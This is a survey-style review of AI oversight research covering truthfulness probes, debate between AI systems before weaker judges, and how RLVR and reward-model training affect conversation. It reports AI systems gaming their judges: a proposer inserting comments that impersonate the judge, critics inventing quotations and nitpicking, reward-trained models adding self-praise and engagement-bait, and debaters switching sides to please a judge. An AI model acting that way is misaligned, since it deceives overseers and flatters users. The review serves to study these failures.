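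Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report more encouraging results. Their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and clear-cut ethical cases. The probes almost completely failed to detect when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user (AUROC of about 0.55), but a probe trained on all the kinds of statement together detected this too. Training on varied labelled examples may therefore solve much of the problem, if somebody has anticipated the relevant failure and can label examples of it.

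### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of arithmetic and politics. They did not test weak-to-strong methods or methods that fine-tune the model. Wen and colleagues used ICM mainly for fine-tuning, so it remains open whether a model fine-tuned on its own labels would also follow political leaning. Canavan and colleagues suggest that rough labels from a weak classifier could help to rebalance the training data. Their tests favored the methods in one respect, because they used true labels to decide which layer to probe and which end of an unsupervised probe's direction meant "true".

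The researchers' main warning is about tasks without true labels. They could see that the answers on LIAR followed politics because they had labels for both politics and factual correctness. A user without those labels would see only confident, consistent answers. The methods' own scores wouldn't reveal the problem either, because labels based on political leaning can be as consistent and as easy to predict from one another as labels based on truth. Testing the method on GSM8K first would give false reassurance.

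Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. People might not discover that the method was inadequate until it failed catastrophically. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but warn that real tasks may have difficulties no one thought to include.

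## Debate: from known answers to contested claims

Unsupervised elicitation gives one confident answer about a political claim, with no opposing argument. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, human or machine, who decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on questions that people can't judge unaided.

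The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to test whether this holds in any particular setting. Most experiments since then have used questions with known answers.

### How the game works

Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's false statements. After training, the developers can drop the debate and use only the answers.

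In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a person asks where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind, so the judge doesn't have to hear everything about the two places.

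The mathematical version replaces the person with a fast algorithm *H* that accepts or rejects. With one answer *x* and one reply *y*, perfect debaters can settle any question *q* of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that some answer survives every possible objection. More rounds allow harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

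Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when the true figure is 78,498. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to a wrong one. Each round halves the range, so after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

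This works because a false total must contain a false part and the judge can check the smallest parts. But advice about the brother can be bad even if every part of it is true.

### A story the judge can't read

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which ones. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters supplied evidence that the judge lacked, and the best-known later experiment has the same design.

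*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

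| Accuracy (%) | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help and no story | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Full story, no debate | 92.5 | about 89 or more |

Reading the story raised the AI judge's accuracy by 44.5 points, to 92.5% without any debate. When the judge hadn't read the story, debate raised its accuracy by about 28 points. Debate could add at most 7.5 points for a judge that already had the story. Human judges gained 28 points from debate and 18 from a single consultant, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Most of the benefit came from hearing from a system that had read the story.

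The consultancy score also depends heavily on how trusting the judge is. Because the consultant is right half the time,

accuracy = ½ × [chance of agreeing when it is right + 1 − chance of agreeing when it is wrong].

In a hypothetical test where half the consultants are assigned the wrong answer, a judge that agrees with 94% of the right consultants and 86% of the wrong ones scores ½ × (0.94 + 0.14) = 54%. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one judge that believed a consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge would do much better with a consultant that chose its own answer and was usually right. Part of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from making the consultant defend wrong answers.

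Better evidence for the original claim came when Khan and colleagues made the systems more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also used QuALITY, but trained debaters instead of selecting their arguments. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and training consultants brought no such gain.

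In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images as well as reading. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. The results were much less impressive when compared with a judge answering the question alone, and debate did not reliably help where the debaters had no information the judge lacked.

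So a researcher who had tested debate only on hidden stories would have expected a gain of nearly 30 points over an unaided judge, and would have been badly wrong about other tasks with answer keys. The woman asking about her brother is in an even less favorable position. The debaters may know more tax law than she does, but unlike the judge of a hidden story, she has information the debaters lack, because they have never met her brother.

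### Judging what is already in view

If the judge can see everything, debate can help only by making the judge check better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then labeled the solution right or wrong. The comparison condition had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it had rejected.

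They scored the judge by macro-F1. The F1 for "right" verdicts combines how often those verdicts are correct with the share of right solutions the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "wrong" verdicts. If 80% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 44%.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
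|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Where debate worked, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. If the verdicts will serve as rewards, this matters more than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

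Elasky and colleagues explain the split by what they call a usable advantage. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved and failed for the other two. How much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict which pairings improved, because that gap was large in all five.

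Five pairings is a small sample, and since the two conditions failed together, we can't tell which mattered. The explanation could also be simpler. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics problems and described the condition as a capability threshold that the judge has to clear.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Leaving them out saves computation, but the result is slightly awkward for the theory, which relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. The benefit here was closer to that of getting a second opinion.

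Elasky and colleagues hope critics could help with fuzzier work, for instance by pointing out a hidden confound in a proposed experiment, but they call this a hypothesis that their experiments don't test. They also advise measuring the gap between critic and judge on the intended tasks before relying on debate. That advice is sensible for code but circular for a fuzzy task, because measuring how often the critic is right requires the answers that debate was meant to help find.

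### Training by debate on mathematics

These experiments mostly used debate to help a judge reach a verdict. Irving and colleagues wanted to use it for training, where a model has thousands of rounds to discover what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such training at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

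In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the reward. Here the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a stronger model from the same family learned to act as both proposer and critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six of the eight were favorable, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

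Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for RLVR with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 45% of the gap between the critic-free run and RLVR. That estimate is uncertain because the gap is under five points and one of its ends comes from a single training run. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

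Two simpler remedies made the results worse. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, as in RLHF, led to faster reward hacking than asking it to evaluate one. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think the critic will hack the judge by default without some such restriction. Even with the cap, the critic learned to nitpick ambiguous wording, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them.

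Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same name, argue that the critic's honesty matters little because developers keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Their argument is reasonable in mathematics, where being right helps the proposer withstand dishonest criticism. On questions of values, however, the proposer's safest strategy may be to agree with the judge.

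At about the same time, another team trained debaters on MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect that the starting model had already nearly mastered the problems.

All of this debate training therefore used either reading questions or mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to domains without verifiable answers the most critical open question, and they expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect there. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small judge and replacing the answer key with a stronger model that is kept out of training. This could show whether debate brings a weak judge closer to a strong one, but it could not reveal mistakes that the strong judge also makes.

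### Disputed claims that have an answer

A judge has no partisan stake in the answer to a mathematics problem, but people come to most public disputes with an opinion and tend to favor information that fits it, a tendency called confirmation bias. They may also defer to a machine they believe is competent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and help from GPT-4, which they described as right most of the time but not always. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage but improved their accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

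This setting is more realistic than consultancy with a random side. It is also harder to beat, because always deferring to the model would score 75%, compared with 50% for always deferring to a consultant with a random side. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the MMLU questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps the successful participants mostly answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, though people may also have talked for longer about the harder questions.

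In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people were already divided, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in both conditions and had reference sources to cite.

| Accuracy before → after (%) | Debate | Consultancy |
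|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Skeptical and mainstream judges both gained about seven points from debate. This is encouraging, because a method that helped only people who already accepted the scientific consensus would be of limited use. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges but was not statistically significant among skeptics. About half of the 15 points came from consultants making mainstream judges less accurate. When these judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

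The subject was controversial, but the claims had to be checkable. Rahman and colleagues took them from a dataset that experts had verified against journal articles, and kept only the 121 that were verifiable and unlikely to go out of date. These criteria would have excluded the question of whether governments should have closed schools.

The largest recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also used claims with known answers. The researchers recruited 507 people and wrote a hundred pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s only encouraged exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The researchers chose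 participants so that about half began with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no source text hidden from the judge.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the statement they were judging (*p* = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These figures are less decisive than they look. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so random guessing on the second answer would have raised its score to 50%, which is more than half of the rise. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, small enough that the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could differ by chance.

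Other parts of the study make the effect more believable. Two more groups read debates and then discussed them with others. Before the discussion, accuracy had already risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests, but both were in the same direction. When people's answers were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

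AI judges read the same debates, with these results when they had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The comparison with people is uneven because most of these models already knew most of the answers. A debate could therefore correct fewer of their answers than of people's, and a clever argument for the false statement could mislead them on more questions.

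Carro and colleagues wrote false general beliefs into the instructions of some judge models. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while the accuracy of a copy with true beliefs rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Both moved further in the direction they already leaned, as people with confirmation bias do, although the models may simply have been following instructions. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

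Adding more AI judges did not solve the problem, as panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When the seven judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion about twice as often as a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer less often than a wrong one (11.1% against 27.8%).

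### Questions that may have no answer

The historical record settles the question about supersonic aircraft, however many people get it wrong, but there is no such record for the woman's question. In an earlier experiment much closer to her question, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

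They started with 300 questions and asked each of four models for its view five times, then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145. They needed stable views to compare a model arguing for its own view with the same model arguing against it. But this probably removed many of the questions on which the models were least certain.

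Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy, so they counted how many debates each side won, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four debaters were more persuasive when defending the view they had expressed beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Debaters may have won when defending their own views because the judge, Haiku, usually shared those views. In debates where both sides spoke at once, Haiku chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, no matter which model was defending it, so it seems to have had its own opinions. Those opinions might have resembled the debaters' if the models had similar training. Argument quality doesn't explain the wins. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which matched the debater's beliefs, it rated the ones against those beliefs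 as clearer and more relevant.

Somebody must establish the right answer to such questions before success can mean that the judge found it. More modest kinds of success are possible, and researchers could measure some of them.

Most questions of value depend partly on facts. The woman, for example, may be wrong about whether tax authorities treat people more leniently if they come forward. Researchers could score a debate on whether it corrected her, as Rahman and colleagues did for claims about masks.

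A verdict also shouldn't depend on things that everyone agrees are irrelevant. When debaters spoke in turn in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. That is a failure whatever the right answer is, and swapping the order is enough to detect it. But a judge who ignored the arguments would pass this test. A fair test would also check whether the verdict changes when a relevant fact is added, such as that the brother has started to repay the money.

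Irving and colleagues' stopping rule suggests a more ambitious standard. Their vacation debate involves taste as well as passports, and it ends when no further statement would change the judge's mind. By this standard, debate would succeed for the woman if she reached a decision she would stand by after hearing the best arguments against it. Agreement between judges would be the wrong measure, because another person with the same kind of brother might reach the opposite decision, and debate could have served both of them well.

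This standard would be hard to turn into a reward, because the judge's verdict doesn't show whether she has considered the matter or has only heard her first inclination put eloquently. On a factual claim, an opponent can counter flattery with evidence, and debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study relied on conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases. An opponent arguing about loyalty may have no comparable evidence. Rewarding wins in such debates could train a model to tell the judge what she already wants to hear. Even without such training, Carro and colleagues' debaters often switched sides before the debate began when a description of the judge suggested disagreement with them.

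## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers: effects on open-ended conversation

Debate training is still experimental, but developers already widely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach models mathematics and code. For conversation, which has no answer key, they mostly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models are expensive to build and easy to exploit, so it would be useful if training on problems with checkable answers also made models better at open-ended conversation.

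### The two objectives

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* the model's response and *a*(*x*) the reference answer. RLVR adjusts the model π to maximize

E[1(ans(*y*) ≡ *a*(*x*))],

where ans(*y*) is the final answer in the response, and 1(…) equals 1 if that answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. RLHF instead maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *r* is the reward model's score for the whole response. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average of the log-ratio penalty that kept Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer close to its starting model, here written π_ref.

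One training problem asks for the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is an odd number. Under RLVR, every response that ends in 3/4 earns a reward of 1, whether its explanation is clear or garbled. A reward model would probably score the clear explanation higher, but it might also score a clear explanation of a wrong answer highly. The woman's message has no reference answer *a*(*x*), so only the second objective, which uses a reward model, applies to it directly.

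### Why finished models can't settle the question

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared models that other teams had trained on mathematics with models they had trained themselves on chat requests, using a reward model. One pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 4.5% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.4% for a version another team had trained by RLVR on mathematics and 54.0% for a version Bhaskar and colleagues had trained on chat.

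The verifier may not explain the difference, because the two versions also practised on different prompts and the teams used different training settings. Other models in the comparison were trained even more differently. A DeepSeek model of the same size scored only 16.2% on AlpacaEval 2, but DeepSeek had trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions, without reinforcement learning.

### One training recipe, different prompts and rewards

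Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. They started their main runs from the same 4-billion-parameter pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Every run used the same optimization algorithm and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

The prompts came from competition mathematics, a collection of web questions with short answers (mostly in science and engineering), and a set of chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model called Skywork, which had no access to the reference answers. Yin and colleagues set β to zero, so no run had a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

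They tested the resulting models on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard similarly compares the model's responses with those from an older GPT-4, on harder requests.

| Run | Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
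|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math-RM | Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RLVR | Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web-RM | Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat-RM | Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

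The choice of prompts and reward hardly mattered on MATH500. Chat training reached 79.2% and RLVR on mathematics reached 79.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. RLVR did better on the much harder AIME competition problems, raising accuracy from 7.7% to 14.3%, while chat training raised it to 11.7%.

RLVR on mathematics improved conversation a good deal, but much less than chat training did. It reached 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2% from chat training. That was still about seven times the base model's 4.3%, even though the RLVR training included no chat requests. On Arena-Hard, RLVR achieved 71% of the gain from chat training.

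The other runs help explain the gap. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts, but 12.7 with web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when responses to a prompt can differ in more than the final answer. With the reward model, the score rose from 34.3% with mathematics prompts to 47.8% with web questions and 61.2% with chat prompts.

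Testing only on mathematics would have made RLVR and chat training look about equally good, but they differed by 31 points in conversation. The tests would not have exaggerated RLVR's benefit, since it gained 8.2 points on MATH500 and 25.6 on AlpacaEval 2, although points on the two scales aren't really comparable. Task selection bias can therefore distort a choice between methods even when the tests don't exaggerate either method's gain.

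### A verifier for chat requests

Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains in conversation require a reward model. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because no run combined chat prompts with a verifier. The chat prompts had no reference answers for a verifier to check against.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, carried out something close to the missing run. For each of 10,000 open-ended requests, a model extracted the important keywords from reference responses written by GPT-4o-mini and wrote small programs to check features such as length and formatting. Half of the reward depended on using the right keywords in the right order, and the other half on passing the style checks.

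Training on open-ended requests with rule-based checks and example responses raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 31.1. Training on the same requests with the Skywork reward model that Yin and colleagues used raised it to 28.8, and RLVR on mathematics alone raised it to 22.6. Rule-based checks can therefore work well for conversation if good example responses are available. The choice of prompts may matter more than whether the reward comes from a rule or a reward model.

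Requiring examples is a serious limitation, though. If GPT-4o-mini's reference response told the woman to talk to her brother first, a response recommending that she report him would probably lose points for missing keywords. The check would be objective, but it would measure how closely a response matches GPT-4o-mini's advice.

### Combining the two kinds of training

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues also tried training on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts, and on one kind followed by the other. Each stage of the sequential runs used 5,000 prompts, so these runs had twice as much training as the mixed ones.

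| Training | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| RLVR on mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then RLVR on mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then RLVR on web questions | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

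All five combinations kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in conversation. Using a verifier for the mathematics half seemed to improve mathematics slightly, but it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5 points. The mathematics improvement may be noise, since the MATH500 score rose from 78.6% to 80.6% when Yin and colleagues repeated the first mixed run with a different random seed. The AlpacaEval 2 scores of those two runs differed by only 1.5 points, so that drop is more likely to be real. It may be partly because the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20, which brought them closer to the verifier's scale.

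The two chat benchmarks also gave conflicting results for the sequential runs. RLVR on mathematics after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but the Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.2%. A researcher's conclusion about whether the second stage damaged the model's conversation would therefore depend on which benchmark they used.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts, and both abilities improved.

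### Learning to answer at all

Training on mathematics problems also made the model better at tasks such as recommending hotels, probably in part because the base model had barely learned to answer requests. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. A model that learns to answer the question and then stop will do better on almost any test.

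The timing fits this explanation. RLVR on mathematics reached 27.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after five passes through the prompts, and ten more passes added less than three points. Chat training improved from 42.4% to 61.2% over the same ten passes.

Better evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their runs on this model. RLVR on mathematics raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Chat training raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. The Llama model also gained less in mathematics, so it may have responded less to this recipe in general. But if the explanation is right, RLVR's large effect on conversation is mostly a one-time benefit for models that have had no other training.

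It is also unclear why training on chat improves mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give correct reasoning higher scores, and they found that chat training reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 as well as formatting errors. However, they did not compare these results with training on random rewards. Jiang and colleagues did, using responses to open-ended requests. Random rewards raised their 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH problems from 54.0% to 59.7%, and the reward model raised it to 59.6%. With random rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.3%, so the gain from random rewards may be specific to the smaller model.

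Random rewards did almost nothing for conversation, raising the smaller model's average from 9.6 to 11.0. The gains there needed an informative reward.

### Who judges the conversation

In Yin and colleagues' study, another AI model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the responses, with no human raters. If it rates responses similarly to the reward model, chat training could have raised the scores by teaching the model to write what this kind of judge rates highly. This effect can be large. In the machine translation contest, a system trained on one learned metric did far better on similar metrics than with human raters.

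Yin and colleagues had a second AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge three of the runs.

| Benchmark and judge | Chat-RM (%) | Math-RLVR (%) | Web-RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by Qwen | 61.2 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by Gemini | 21.9 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by Qwen | 79.4 | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by Gemini | 40.5 | 32.8 | 32.9 |

Gemini also rated the chat-trained model's responses best, but it gave all three models much lower scores. Chat training's lead over RLVR on mathematics fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Because chat training still came first, the result probably doesn't depend on one judge, but it could still reflect preferences that AI judges share, such as a preference for answers that sound thorough.

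Response length explains little of the chat-trained model's lead. Its typical AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens long, compared with about 440 for the two models trained with verifiers, but it still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

Other habits are harder to correct for. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained a model with a Skywork reward model, the share of responses containing self-praise, such as calling the answer comprehensive, rose by 22 percentage points, and the share ending with an offer designed to keep the user talking rose by 23. As an experiment, they also added a bonus for the word "absolutely", and within 100 training steps about 95% of responses contained it. A reward model with any similar quirk would have a similar effect, though probably less visible.

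Bhaskar and colleagues ran a small blind test in which people ranked responses to 50 chat requests. In 31 cases (62%), people preferred a model trained to reason before answering over a similar model that answered directly. This is encouraging, but it could be luck. Both models had trained with a reward model, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer chat training to RLVR.

Even perfect human judging would leave some replies hard to evaluate. Conversation is fuzzy, but much of it is fairly easy to supervise. A person who asks for a hotel in Hong Kong can see whether the reply is relevant and readable, and can check the prices. Someone who asks for personal advice can see that the reply is sympathetic and well organized, but not whether following it will go badly. Higher scores on AlpacaEval 2 are therefore good evidence about the first kind of request and weak evidence about the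 second.

The models were also small. The pattern held at 8 billion parameters, twice the size, where chat training scored 63.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and RLVR on mathematics scored 35.6%. But Yin and colleagues limited training responses to 3,072 tokens and did not study models that reason at length, as leading models do. Tests in which experts grade leading models' work are better evidence about those models.

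### More subjects, but still short answers

Perhaps RLVR would do better with a wider range of questions. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, collected about 230,000 questions in subjects including physics, finance and history. They started from about 5 million web entries and had a Gemini model keep those with clear, short answers. Another Gemini model then tried each question eight times, and they removed the questions it always got right as too easy and those it always got wrong as probably faulty.

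The wider range made answers harder to check. A rule-based verifier rejects "4.9 N·m" when the reference is "4.9 J", although the two are equal. Among answers that Gemini judged correct, the rule-based verifier accepted 22.2%. Ma and colleagues instead trained a small language model to compare answers, and it accepted 78.7% of them.

The extra subjects helped on tests with answer keys. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the full set scored 39.5% on SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate-level subjects, compared with 35.6% when trained on the mathematics questions alone. Its mathematics average was also higher, at 53.9% compared with 48.6%. With 7 billion parameters, training on the full set gave a better SuperGPQA score but a slightly worse mathematics average.

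Ma and colleagues did not test their 4-billion-parameter model on conversation, but Yin and colleagues did. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as a model trained with RLVR on 5,000 mathematics problems, although it had trained on 46 times as many questions. Training on a wider variety of subjects apparently isn't enough to improve conversation. The questions covered many fields, but the filter had removed any without a short answer, including any like the woman's.

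### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models and then ran a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model.

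| Average accuracy (%) | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| "Non-reasoning" tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its other abilities. For example, its accuracy at following simple instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after imitation, but was 70.0% after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less, which may be why it did less harm.

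Comparisons of finished models are also hard to trust because a model that learned mathematics by imitation may be poor at conversation because of the imitation rather than the mathematics. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to imitate 5,000 worked solutions, its MATH500 score fell from 71.6% to 65.8% and its AlpacaEval 2 score barely moved. But training Jiang and colleagues' small model to imitate 10,000 of GPT-4o-mini's responses raised its score on open-ended tasks from 9.6 to 26.7.

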